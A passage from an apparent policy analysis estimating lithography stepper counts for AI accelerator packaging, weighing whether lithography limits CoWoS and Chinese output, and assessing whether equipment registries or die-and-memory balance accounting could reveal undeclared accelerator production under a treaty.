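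The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer. Hu and colleagues built one measuring 43 by 58 millimetres, about three reticle fields, and 20 interposers of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer with a 3-millimetre edge margin. About 16 fit at 3.5 fields, the size TSMC has made in volume since 2024. Sixteen is a fair figure for recent products but may be too high for the next ones. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 595,000 wafers and 5.4 million NVIDIA chips in 2026, or about nine chips per wafer. That may understate how many fit, because some of the wafers may go into other products, such as NVIDIA's Vera CPU, and some chips will fail or ship later. If nine is right, though, 160,000 packages need nearly 18,000 wafers and five older steppers.

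Utilisation of 80 percent is simply an assumption.

### Varying the inputs

Each row below changes only what it names. The number of packages stays at 160,000 a month.

| Change | Older steppers needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | Mixed, as above |
| 125 wafers an hour | 1.4 | Canon, low dose |
| 53 wafers an hour | 3.2 | Canon, high dose |
| 60% utilisation | 3.4 | Assumption |
| 9 packages a wafer | 4.5 | Morgan Stanley's forecast |
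| 20 exposures | 5.0 | Designs with seven or eight wiring layers |
| 34 wafers an hour | 5.0 | Assumption |
| 20 exposures, 34 wafers an hour and 60% utilisation | 13.4 | Mostly assumption |

The last row, which rounds up to 14 steppers, is a pessimistic case. Its speed of 34 wafers an hour is well below what Canon quotes even at the high dose, and would fit a very old machine or one that loses a lot of time changing masks.

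Twenty exposures is more realistic. Samsung's proposed eight-layer interposer would need about that many. Hou and colleagues built a test structure with seven redistribution layers, which take fourteen exposures, not counting the copper posts and bumps. Their structure is 91 millimetres square, so only five fit on a wafer. At the original speed and utilisation, making 160,000 of them a month would require at least twelve steppers. But a package that large also holds more processors and memory, so the number of steppers per unit of computing power rises much less than the number per package.

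### Dividing the work between KrF and i-line machines

The example assumes that the same kind of stepper prints every layer, but TSMC probably prints the fine wiring on KrF scanners. If so, six of the ten exposures would use machines that the wide registry covers. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:860N* page lists a throughput of 260 wafers an hour for a current KrF model. At 80 percent utilisation, the wiring for 10,000 interposer wafers would use 40 percent of one such scanner's capacity, and the other four exposures would keep one older i-line stepper busy.

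Stitching would require more scanner time. If every wafer made a separate full pass for each of four masks, the six wiring exposures would become 24 and the line would need 1.6 KrF scanners. That is an upper limit, because each pass would print only part of the wafer.

CoWoS-L, introduced with NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators according to Epoch AI, needs even less scanner time because only the bridges have fine wiring. Suppose each package contains ten bridges of the size Intel is testing, 3 by 18 millimetres. Nearly 1,200 of them fit on a wafer, so 160,000 packages need about 1,400 bridge wafers a month at perfect yield. At eight exposures per wafer, one KrF scanner could print them all in about 42 hours. With ten wiring layers instead of three, the work would take about five days. A wide registry would include that scanner, but a fab could do this work between other jobs without the registry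 showing it.

### Adding the memory

If each package carries 8 stacks of 12 DRAM dies, or 96 dies, the 160,000 packages need 15.4 million good dies a month. At 400 good dies a wafer, that takes 38,400 DRAM wafers. If each wafer needs four packaging exposures, they need 153,600 exposures a month, enough to occupy 3.9 older steppers.

The figure of 400 good dies per wafer is plausible. Epoch AI uses a footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres for an HBM stack, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so 400 good ones means a die yield of around 80 percent. But the figure leaves out stacking losses. If only 70 percent of stacks work, as Reuters reported for SK hynix's HBM3E, and each failed stack wastes all its dies, the memory needs about 55,000 wafers and six steppers. At a stack yield of 25 percent, within the range reported for CXMT, it needs about 154,000 wafers and 16 steppers.

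At least three exposures are needed, one for the vias and one for the bumps on each side. The fourth allows for pad openings or a back-side wiring step. Not all four would use packaging steppers. Vias made midway through the chip process, as SK hynix's are, need a lithography tool suited to a front-end fab, while vias made last can use a cheaper packaging-plant tool, according to Garrou (2016), in *IFTLE 294 ECTC 2016*, an account of a cost study by the Belgian research centre imec. If one exposure moves to the fab, the remaining three need 2.9 steppers.

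These totals exclude two smaller jobs, which together add about half a stepper. The processor wafers need at least one exposure for their microbumps, and the base dies under the memory stacks need their own vias and bumps.

### Front-end scanners for the same accelerators

The same formula works for front-end scanners. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, with a yield between 40 and 70 percent, most likely around 60. About 62 dies fit on a wafer, and at a 60 percent yield 37 of them would work, so making 160,000 packages a month takes about 8,600 processor wafers.

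NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography layers, 20 of them with EUV. He estimates that an EUV scanner processes roughly 75 wafers an hour, with 90 percent uptime. If the processors in the example were made with that process but were the same size as the B200's, they would need 8,600 × 20 / (75 × 730 × 0.9) = 3.5 EUV scanners. Across the range of die yields, the number would be between 3 and just over 5. The other 50 layers would need about three more scanners if they all ran at the speed of ASML's KrF model, though some would use slower or faster machines.

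The memory also needs EUV. Chen reports in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* that SK hynix planned five EUV layers for its newest DRAM process, up from four in the previous one. Five layers on 38,400 wafers would take 3.9 scanners at Patel's speed. Chen assumes that SK hynix will add 100,000 wafers a month with 20 scanners, half of those it ordered, which implies a lower output per machine. At that rate, the example's memory would take 7.7 scanners. DRAM also has dozens of layers that don't use EUV. Assuming there are 40, they would need about ten more scanners.

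| Part of the accelerator | EUV scanners | Other front-end scanners | Older packaging steppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and interposers | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Memory | 3.9–7.7 | about 10 | 3.9 |
| Total | 7.4–11.2 | about 13 | 6.4 |

The packaging column assigns all the interposer work to steppers, as in the original example. The front-end columns leave out the memory's base dies.

Patel's estimate for a whole data centre provides a check on the EUV total. He says a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, and needs three and a half EUV scanners. His arithmetic works if the scanners run for a year. In a year, the example uses enough processor wafers for 1.9 gigawatts and enough DRAM wafers for 2.7 gigawatts. That implies between 6.6 and 9.5 EUV scanners, which is close to the total above.

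The same accelerators require almost as many older packaging steppers as EUV scanners, but the number needed is a poor guide to which would be harder for a government to obtain. Patel estimates that an EUV scanner costs $300 million to $400 million and that ASML currently makes about 70 a year. Several companies sell packaging steppers.

### What a small count means for a register

If one of a line's three steppers breaks down, the plant's output falls by a fifth, from 10,000 wafers a month to about 7,900, until it finds a replacement. This assumes the three steppers had little spare capacity, as they would with 2.5 machines' worth of work. In the pessimistic case with fourteen steppers, losing one reduces output by only about 3 percent.

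A hidden programme would need very few machines. One that made 10,000 packages a month would, on Patel's figures, fill a data centre of roughly 120 to 170 megawatts in a year. Its interposers and memory together would use 40 percent of one older stepper's time, or 1.5 steppers under the pessimistic assumptions about speed, utilisation and interposer layer count. Two steppers is a sensible estimate in both cases, because the programme would need at least one for interposers and one for memory unless it did both in the same plant.

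An office that registers packaging steppers would have trouble noticing two missing machines. There are probably a few thousand such steppers worldwide, at most. If there are about 1,400, a register that is 99 percent complete omits 14, which could do the packaging lithography for about 350,000 accelerators a month at the original speed and utilisation. Patel estimates that chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV scanners, so an equally complete EUV register would omit about three. Three missing scanners would still be serious, but they would be much harder to lose track of, because ASML takes each scanner apart, ships it on many planes and spends months reassembling and testing it at the customer's site.

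The number of steppers at a declared plant is also a poor guide to its output. Three older steppers could process about 2,200 interposer wafers a month if each wafer needed twenty exposures and each stepper ran at 34 wafers an hour with 60 percent utilisation. With ten exposures per wafer, 125 wafers an hour and 90 percent utilisation, they could process nearly 25,000. As with the HBM share, records detailed enough to narrow that elevenfold range would probably include the output itself.

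## Whether lithography limits packaging output

A well-documented shortage of packaging capacity has limited how many accelerators chip companies can make since 2023. There is almost no direct evidence that a lack of lithography machines causes this shortage. Cutting off the supply of new lithography machines would limit packaging capacity, but so would cutting off the supply of nearly any other machine the plants use.

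### How short packaging capacity has been

Estimates of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity come from analysts and the trade press. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a slightly lower figure for 2027.

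| Period | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 17,500–20,000 | Half the 2024 figure |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | TechPowerUp |
| Around the end of 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | TrendForce |
| 2026 | over 106,000, with 120,000–130,000 planned for the year's end | Tom's Hardware, TrendForce |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–227,000 | Chen, Tom's Hardware |

The 2023 row is based on TechPowerUp's report that TSMC was doubling its capacity in 2024. It also fits TSMC's forecast, reported by TrendForce, that capacity will grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80 percent a year, the 2027 targets imply a capacity of 19,000 to 22,000 wafers a month in 2023.

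Demand has outpaced this growth. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) finds that the shortage began in 2023 and has persisted since. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company's finance chief promised customers sufficient capacity, but he did not claim that the shortage was over. TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices by up to 20 percent for CoWoS wafers, which already sell for around $10,000 each according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026).

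NVIDIA has booked the most CoWoS capacity. Morgan Stanley expected it to take about 60 percent of CoWoS wafers in 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA and Apple dominate TSMC's combined capacity for advanced chipmaking and packaging.

Wafer counts overstate how quickly the supply of accelerators can grow, because the packages keep getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticle fields at a yield above 98 percent and plans 9.5 fields for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. A wafer fits about ten square interposers of 5.5 fields but only five of 9.5 fields. If TSMC made only its largest package, its output would fall from 1.25 million packages a month in 2026 to 1.1 million in 2027, even as its wafer output rose from 125,000 to 227,000 a month. Total computing power would still rise, because the larger packages hold more processors.

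### Wafers, memory, substrates and power

By 2026 packaging was no longer the only serious shortage. NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD were moving accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about the same time. TrendForce reports that TSMC raised 3-nanometre capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month early in the year to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, but demand still exceeded it. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run the process above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some layers to other fabs.

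SemiAnalysis also calculated that moving a quarter of smartphone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to AI would allow about 700,000 more of NVIDIA's Rubin processors. TSMC would have to package the extra processors and NVIDIA would have to find memory for them, so SemiAnalysis evidently considered wafers a tighter limit than packaging or memory.

A rough calculation suggests that TSMC's capacities for advanced processor wafers and for CoWoS packaging are fairly well matched. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's monthly targets as 165,000 3-nanometre wafers and 125,000 CoWoS wafers. AI chips take just under 60 percent of the 3-nanometre wafers, or about 97,000. At 16 packages per CoWoS wafer and two large processor dies per package, 125,000 CoWoS wafers would need about 107,000 processor wafers, more than the 97,000 available. At nine packages per wafer, they would need only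 60,000, and packaging would be the tighter limit. Blackwell processors, which use an older process, add to the demand for packaging. The bottleneck could therefore move between wafers and packaging as customers change designs, even if TSMC's equipment stayed the same.

HBM is scarce too. The Decoder reports that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, presumably for the same amount of memory, and that HBM4 could raise this to nearly four times. Memory makers can't increase HBM output without giving up a lot of ordinary DRAM, and rising memory prices are already weakening demand for smartphones.

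Which part is in short supply also depends on the buyer, so one company could be waiting for packaging capacity in the same month that another has the capacity but lacks substrates. TrendForce's April analysis describes how NVIDIA reserved wafers, CoWoS, HBM and substrates early, along with T-glass, a glass cloth used in the substrates. Google and others were slower to secure critical components, and material shortages then held back their products.

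A data centre without enough electricity can't run its accelerators, but that doesn't stop TSMC from making them. If power were limiting production, buyers would be cutting orders, but in October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from slightly over 40 percent to 44 percent.

CoWoS was probably the main limit from 2023 to 2025, and in 2026 it shared that role with 3-nanometre wafers and HBM. It still seems to have held back some sales in July. In StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a record of TSMC's earnings call, TSMC argues that rival packaging services help its chipmaking business because packaging is in short supply. This argument makes most sense if TSMC could sell more wafers when other companies packaged them, although TSMC also had an obvious reason to play down the threat from Intel.

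TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected in March that TSMC would be short of wafer capacity for at least two years. If both are right, wafers will be the tighter limit next year. But such forecasts have a poor record. In June 2025, DIGITIMES thought a CoWoS shortage was unlikely in 2026. It expected capacity of about 1.3 million wafers for the year. Excluding the 28 percent in CoWoS-like services, that is about 78,000 wafers a month of CoWoS itself. TSMC built considerably more CoWoS capacity than that and still ran short.

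### Which inputs the packaging plants lack

Packaging plants are short of equipment in general. In July, Chen put lead times for their tools at seven to nine months or more. By October, according to Tom's Hardware, lead times for chipmaking tools had grown to as long as eight months, up from three to six. TSMC was placing orders at existing prices instead of pressing for discounts as it usually does. Neither account identifies which machine has the longest lead time, and TrendForce's analysis refers only to "production equipment".

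A long lead time doesn't always limit output. Wei has said that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to t.media, a little-known news site. If TSMC's plans don't change, it can order a tool with an eight-month lead time long before the clean room is ready. Lead times become a problem when plans change faster than suppliers can deliver. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. Waiting for tools of many kinds probably delayed some of the expansion in 2026.

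Clean rooms take even longer to build. According to Wallstreetcn's account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, the company has nearly 25 construction projects worldwide, including 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chipmaking and packaging over the next few years. TrendForce reported that TSMC has also raised CoWoS-S capacity by reallocating equipment, which suggests at least some machines can move between lines when new ones are late.

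| Input | Evidence that it limits output | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML's faster machine; TSMC's plan to buy interposers from another foundry | No report of a shortage specific to lithography |
| Bonders | Hanmi's dispute with SK hynix nearly stopped HBM shipments in 2025 | Concerned one supplier and one product |
| Via etchers | SemiAnalysis called via tooling the main bottleneck in converting DRAM lines to HBM | Applies to HBM more than to interposers |
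| Plating and inspection | General lead times for packaging tools | No separate figures |
| Testers | Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor | Testing time can fall as products mature |
| Clean rooms | Two to three years to build | The figure is for fabs, and packaging plants may be quicker |
| Substrates and glass cloth | Shortages held back Google and others | Affected buyers unequally |

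Testing has probably strained equipment more than lithography has. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as NVIDIA's previous generation, Hopper, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. A plant that needed 100 testers for Hopper would need 300 to 400 for as many Blackwells. Lithography demand per wafer has grown much less. Even going from three wiring layers to eight only doubles the number of exposures, from about ten to twenty.

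Bonders have the best-documented supply problem, and suppliers have responded. *ASE expands globally as Hanmi Semiconductor targets CoWoS packaging demand* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Hanmi is moving from HBM tools into other advanced packaging. For hybrid bonding, Hsiao names the Dutch company Besi as the current leader and describes a growing group of competitors that may soon include ASML.

### The case for lithography

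ASML's entry into packaging suggests that exposure is more than a trivial part of customers' work, since they would otherwise have little use for the up to fourfold gain in productivity that ASML claims for the XT:260. But a company can enter a growing market even if it has no shortage. Hsiao describes equipment makers in general turning to packaging for growth as transistors become harder to shrink.

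The scanner's speed matters more if clean-room space is scarce. At the rates used earlier for tool counts, 125,000 interposer wafers a month need about 32 older steppers or eight XT:260s. Replacing the older machines would free the floor space of up to 24 steppers for bonders or plating tools. Slow steppers can therefore reduce a plant's output even when steppers are easy to buy, because they take up room that could hold other tools the plant is short of.

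TSMC's agreement with GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes mainly older kinds of chips, is the most interesting evidence for a lithography bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Interposers are the part of the package that requires the most demanding lithography, so TSMC may be short of scanners for the fine wiring. It may equally be short of clean-room space, etchers or plating tools, which interposers also need, or it may want production in America. Volume production won't ramp up until the first half of 2028, so the deal does not ease the 2026 shortage.

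The growth in CoWoS capacity is harder to reconcile with a persistent lithography shortage. TSMC increased capacity six- or sevenfold between 2023 and 2026, and ASML reported shipping its first XT:260 only in the second half of 2025, so older machines must have done most of the lithography. Going from 125,000 to 227,000 wafers a month would take about 26 more of the older steppers, or seven XT:260s. Those numbers would double at twenty exposures per wafer, but they would still be small for a market with several suppliers.

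The revenue at stake also suggests that a stepper shortage would be short. One older stepper can expose about 4,000 interposer wafers a month at ten exposures each, which supports $40 million of monthly revenue at $10,000 a wafer. If TSMC were losing that much because it lacked a stepper, it could afford to pay several times the normal price, buy used machines or take one from a less profitable line. The same reasoning applies to any fairly cheap machine with several makers, so it can't show which tool is scarce.

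### How to recognise a lithography shortage

Suppose a plant has three older steppers that can expose 11,900 wafers a month, bonders that can handle 10,000, and testers that can handle 8,000. The plant ships 8,000 wafers' worth of packages a month, and its steppers run 54 percent of the time. Adding a fourth stepper would not raise output, but adding 25 percent more testers would raise it to 10,000, the most the bonders can handle.

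If the bonders and testers could each handle 15,000 wafers, the steppers would limit output to 11,900. Unfinished wafers would pile up at the steppers, and the later machines would be idle some of the time. Output would fall soon after a stepper broke down and rise soon after a new one started. TSMC could determine whether steppers are the limit from a few weeks of machine logs, but it doesn't publish them.

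Outsiders have to rely on weaker signs. In a lithography shortage, steppers would take longer to arrive than bonders or testers, and used i-line machines would rise in price faster than other used equipment. Plants might move bump layers onto direct imaging machines, even though these are slower. Packages that need twenty exposures would become scarcer than those that need ten. In a general shortage, lead times and prices would rise for all kinds of equipment, which is closer to what the reports from 2026 describe.

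According to Chen, toolmakers in July were waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them and feared that the delay would lead to price-cutting. This is some evidence that lithography was not the bottleneck, because a supplier of the one machine limiting output of $10,000 wafers would have little reason to cut its price. But the worried companies may not have included stepper makers, and by October TSMC had stopped bargaining for discounts.

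Packaging is spreading to other companies, which also suggests that tools are available. Wang reports that TSMC's outsourced packaging partners are expanding. According to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026), analysts in Taiwan expect Intel to offer the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. If steppers were scarce, these companies would be competing with TSMC for them. Some of the companies take over only the later steps and get their interposers elsewhere, so their growth is better evidence about the supply of steppers for bumps than about the supply of scanners for fine wiring.

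### What a cut in supply would do

If every maker stopped selling packaging lithography tools tomorrow, TSMC could keep packaging accelerators at its present rate. Running its steppers 90 percent of the time instead of 80 would also give it 12.5 percent more exposures, enough for about three months of growth at 60 percent a year. After that, lithography would limit packaging output, and TSMC would have to transfer machines from other work or stop expanding.

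A complete embargo on saws, plating baths or grinders would also eventually stop growth in packaging output, as it would for any necessary machine, so the thought experiment shows only that lithography tools are necessary. Under a partial embargo, which is more realistic, TSMC could buy tools for most of the same layers from other suppliers.

Cutting off substrates or glass cloth would work much faster than banning sales of steppers. A plant uses up these materials with every package and would have to stop once its stocks ran out, whereas a stepper lasts for decades. Withdrawing service from existing machines would also work sooner. SK hynix came close to such a disruption when Hanmi recalled its engineers. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, propose that governments stop ASML from servicing China's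 immersion scanners, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. Old i-line steppers are simpler, and their owners could probably keep them running more easily without the maker's help.

### What limits China

TSMC's shortage is weak evidence about China, where companies have trouble with logic chips and memory as well as packaging. A Chinese securities report from March 2026 nevertheless argued that packaging was the binding constraint, saying that advanced packaging and testing "will determine the upper limit of computing power supply" (quoted in Wilcox 2026, *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*). Securities firms write such reports for investors, who may own shares in packaging companies, so the claim needs support from other sources.

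Chinese foundries can't easily make finer transistors, so chip designers try to get more performance by joining several dies in one package. SJ Semiconductor describes this as the most practical way for China to build powerful chips with its own manufacturing processes. A Chinese accelerator may therefore need more packaging than one with finer transistors to reach the same computing power.

SJ Semiconductor's results for the first half of 2026 don't look like those of a company selling a scarce service. Revenue from multi-chip packaging, which includes interposers, grew by only 2.61 percent from a year earlier, while bumping and wafer testing grew by 13.55 percent and simpler wafer-level packaging by 10.60 percent. The cost of sales rose faster than revenue, partly because of depreciation and labour for new capacity, and the gross margin fell from 31.8 to 30.1 percent. TSMC, by contrast,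 is considering a 20 percent price increase.

The company wasn't short of machines either, as far as its accounts show. Its construction in progress fell by 36 percent, mainly because newly installed equipment went into use, and the money it owed suppliers rose by 39 percent because it had bought more production equipment. It doesn't say how much of this equipment was for multi-chip packaging, and new machines can take months to qualify. Prices may also have fallen while volumes rose. Still, the company installed a lot of equipment and its main business barely grew, so it was probably limited by something other than a shortage of steppers.

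The supply of materials may be what limits packaging output. SJ Semiconductor reports that core materials for multi-chip packaging are in tight supply, though it doesn't name them. If this shortage held back its growth, the securities report could be right that packaging limits Chinese accelerators, but the remedy would be more materials. The company also says that limited advanced chipmaking capacity could reduce demand for its services, and warns of possible overcapacity in advanced packaging.

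China has other packaging companies, including Tongfu Microelectronics. Wilcox describes how Tongfu acquired a permanent licence to AMD's packaging technology in 2016, when it bought control of two AMD plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia. Tongfu can use the technology at those plants for any customer, and it has named Huawei's chip design subsidiary as an important one. The licence covers basic processes, not TSMC-style interposers, so it doesn't prove that Tongfu can package a modern accelerator. But orders that SJ Semiconductor didn't get may have gone to Tongfu, which is another reason not to treat one company's revenue as a measure of China's whole packaging industry.

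Fedasiuk and Torres consider logic fabrication the most consequential of China's three bottlenecks and the hardest to overcome. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its finest chips with immersion scanners, and its 5-nanometre yields may be as low as 20 percent. But Fedasiuk and Torres's own estimate of scanner capacity doesn't suggest a shortage. They calculate that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers, while Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. Even if each wafer yielded only ten good dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers. The estimate assumes that the scanners run nonstop and make nothing else, so actual capacity is far lower. Still, if logic is the limit, poor yield or other fab equipment is a likelier cause than too few scanners.

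The most direct evidence of scarcity is in HBM, where Chinese chip designers support CXMT's wasteful HBM3E production, which they would hardly do if they had good alternatives. HBM is probably the tightest limit on Chinese accelerator production at present, with logic fabrication a close second, but neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the output figures needed to confirm which limit is tighter.

Lithography is unlikely to limit Chinese packaging, even if the securities report is right. If Huawei reached its target and put two dies in each accelerator, it would need to package 800,000 accelerators a year. At 16 packages per wafer, that is about 4,200 interposer wafers a month, roughly what one older stepper can process. AMIES has already announced its 500th stepper.

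## What a register of front-end scanners would not show

Packaging steppers could still belong in a treaty if listing them helped inspectors find accelerators that a front-end registry would not reveal. Scanners print the processor dies and the DRAM, but months can pass before those parts are assembled into an accelerator, and in that time they may sit in a warehouse or cross several borders. Inspectors have to track the parts as well as the machines to find out whether a state has built more accelerators than it declared.

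### A balance of dies, memory stacks and packages

Nuclear inspectors check a plant by adding up what it had and what it received, subtracting what it shipped and what it still has, and investigating the difference. The same method works for processor dies:

dies at the start + dies made or imported = dies used in packaging + dies exported or scrapped + dies left at the end

HBM stacks have their own account of the same form. The two accounts meet at the packaging plant, because every package of a given design takes a fixed number of each part:

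dies used in packaging = dies per package × accelerators finished / packaging yield

Suppose a country starts the year with no dies or HBM stacks in stock, then makes 1 million good dies and obtains 3.6 million stacks. It declares 360,000 finished accelerators, each with two dies and eight stacks, and reports a packaging yield of 90 percent. Its plants must have started 400,000 packages, which used 800,000 dies and 3.2 million stacks. The country also declares 100,000 unused dies and no unused stacks. That leaves 100,000 dies and 400,000 stacks missing, exactly enough for another 50,000 packages, or 45,000 undeclared accelerators at the same yield. A counting error could explain a gap in one account, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for matching gaps in both.

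The country could hide the gap by claiming a lower packaging yield. At an 80 percent yield, making 360,000 good accelerators would take 450,000 packages, 900,000 dies and 3.6 million stacks, so both accounts would balance. Inspectors could test the claim by counting failed packages. An 80 percent yield would leave 90,000 of them, but the plants would have only about 45,000.

A scanner registry gives inspectors very little of this information.

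| Quantity | What a front-end scanner registry provides | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies made | An upper limit on wafers | The fab's count of good dies |
| HBM stacks made | A loose upper limit on DRAM wafers | Memory makers' test and shipping records |
| Dies and stacks already in storage | Nothing | A declared inventory that inspectors count |
| Packages finished | Nothing | Final test records and failed packages |
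| Accelerators declared | Nothing | Serial numbers checked at data centres |

Even the estimate of dies made is rough, because inspectors need to know the die yield as well as how many wafers a fab can process. If the figure of 1 million dies is based on a 60 percent yield, then with the 40 to 70 percent range given earlier for NVIDIA's B200, the actual number could be anywhere from 670,000 to 1.17 million. That range is five times as wide as the gap of 100,000 dies.

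A list of packaging lithography tools wouldn't reveal the gap either. The 50,000 missing packages need about 3,100 interposer wafers, which one older stepper could process in less than a month.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The best-documented case of processor dies separated from their packaging involves Huawei, whose Ascend series is China's leading line of AI accelerators. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but TSMC still made large numbers of Ascend 910B dies on orders from front companies, and the dies ended up with Huawei.

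The usual figure of more than 2 million dies comes from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS attributes the figure to unnamed government officials and adds the caution "if true". The Tom's Hardware headline *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* refers to chips, but the CSIS figure is for dies, and each of Huawei's newer 910C accelerators contains two.

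*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure, more than 2.9 million dies. We can't tell from Huawei's spending which figure is right. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese company. At an assumed $10,000 each, that is 50,000 wafers. About 80 dies of the 910B's size fit on a wafer, so there would have been 4 million dies, good and bad. Two million good dies would mean a yield of 50 percent and 2.9 million a yield of 72 percent, both of which are believable.

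TechInsights and TSMC uncovered the orders, according to Tom's Hardware. Tweakers' Dutch account of Reuters' reporting says that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo when the case became public in late 2024 and could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The US Commerce Department restricted advanced foundry orders to approved customers in January 2025, after Huawei had already obtained the dies.

Huawei kept packaging the TSMC dies. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found dies made by TSMC, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These contain about 2 million dies in total. Industry sources told CSIS that only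 about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. If that rate applied to every unit, Huawei used about 2.6 million dies, some of them from SMIC. So if TSMC made 2.9 million dies, at least 300,000 were left at the end of 2025, but if it made 2 million, there may have been none left.

A complete scanner registry would not have exposed any of this, because TSMC's scanners were in known fabs, doing their normal work, and every entry would have been correct. The problem was the customer's identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) finds that enhanced customer checks can uncover hidden ownership before a sale but can't track the goods afterwards.

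Taking an accelerator apart can show who made a die but may not show when. After analysts found TSMC technology in a 910B, heise's *Surprise* listed three possible explanations: Huawei had stored dies bought up to 2020, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through others, or SMIC had become better at copying TSMC's process. TSMC's order and delivery records could have helped distinguish between them.

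Stored dies are nevertheless the best argument for listing packaging tools. Once a state has enough dies and memory, it no longer needs a front-end scanner for either, and packaging is the main manufacturing step left to detect. But inspectors would have very little equipment to find, because two older steppers could print the interposers for all 2.9 million dies in about a year at the rates used earlier for tool counts. It would be much easier to check a declared stock that inspectors had counted and sealed than to keep track of two steppers.

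### Stockpiled memory

Huawei's dies were useful only because it also had high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, of which Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates. CSIS notes that the plan had leaked in August, which gave Huawei several months to buy legally.

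Epoch AI's estimate of how much was left at the start of 2026 is a real example of the balance described above. It assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80 percent of packages worked.

| Item | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Obtained before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's assumed share | 10.4 million |
| Used for about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each | 1.5 million |
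| Used for about 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
| Left entering 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. But this result is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either one changes it a lot. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000 910Cs, or about 410,000 if it received 90 percent.

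Smuggling makes the estimate even less certain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. By that estimate, smuggling adds enough memory for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

Market reports suggest that the stockpile has been shrinking. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the accelerator was no longer available. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story from September, gives a price of more than 110,000 yuan for a 910C board, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year. It also says that Chinese chipmakers increasingly depend on grey-market memory, typically paying several times the price abroad. None of these reports gives the number of stacks still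 in storage, and a board on sale in September could have left the packaging plant a year earlier.

A list of packaging lithography tools would not show how much HBM is in storage, because a finished stack itself needs no further lithography. Shipping records from the three main memory makers could help far more, since a treaty body could use them to total the stacks each buyer had received. It would still have to find out what happened to the stacks after delivery, as the Chinese case shows.

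### Packaging in a third country

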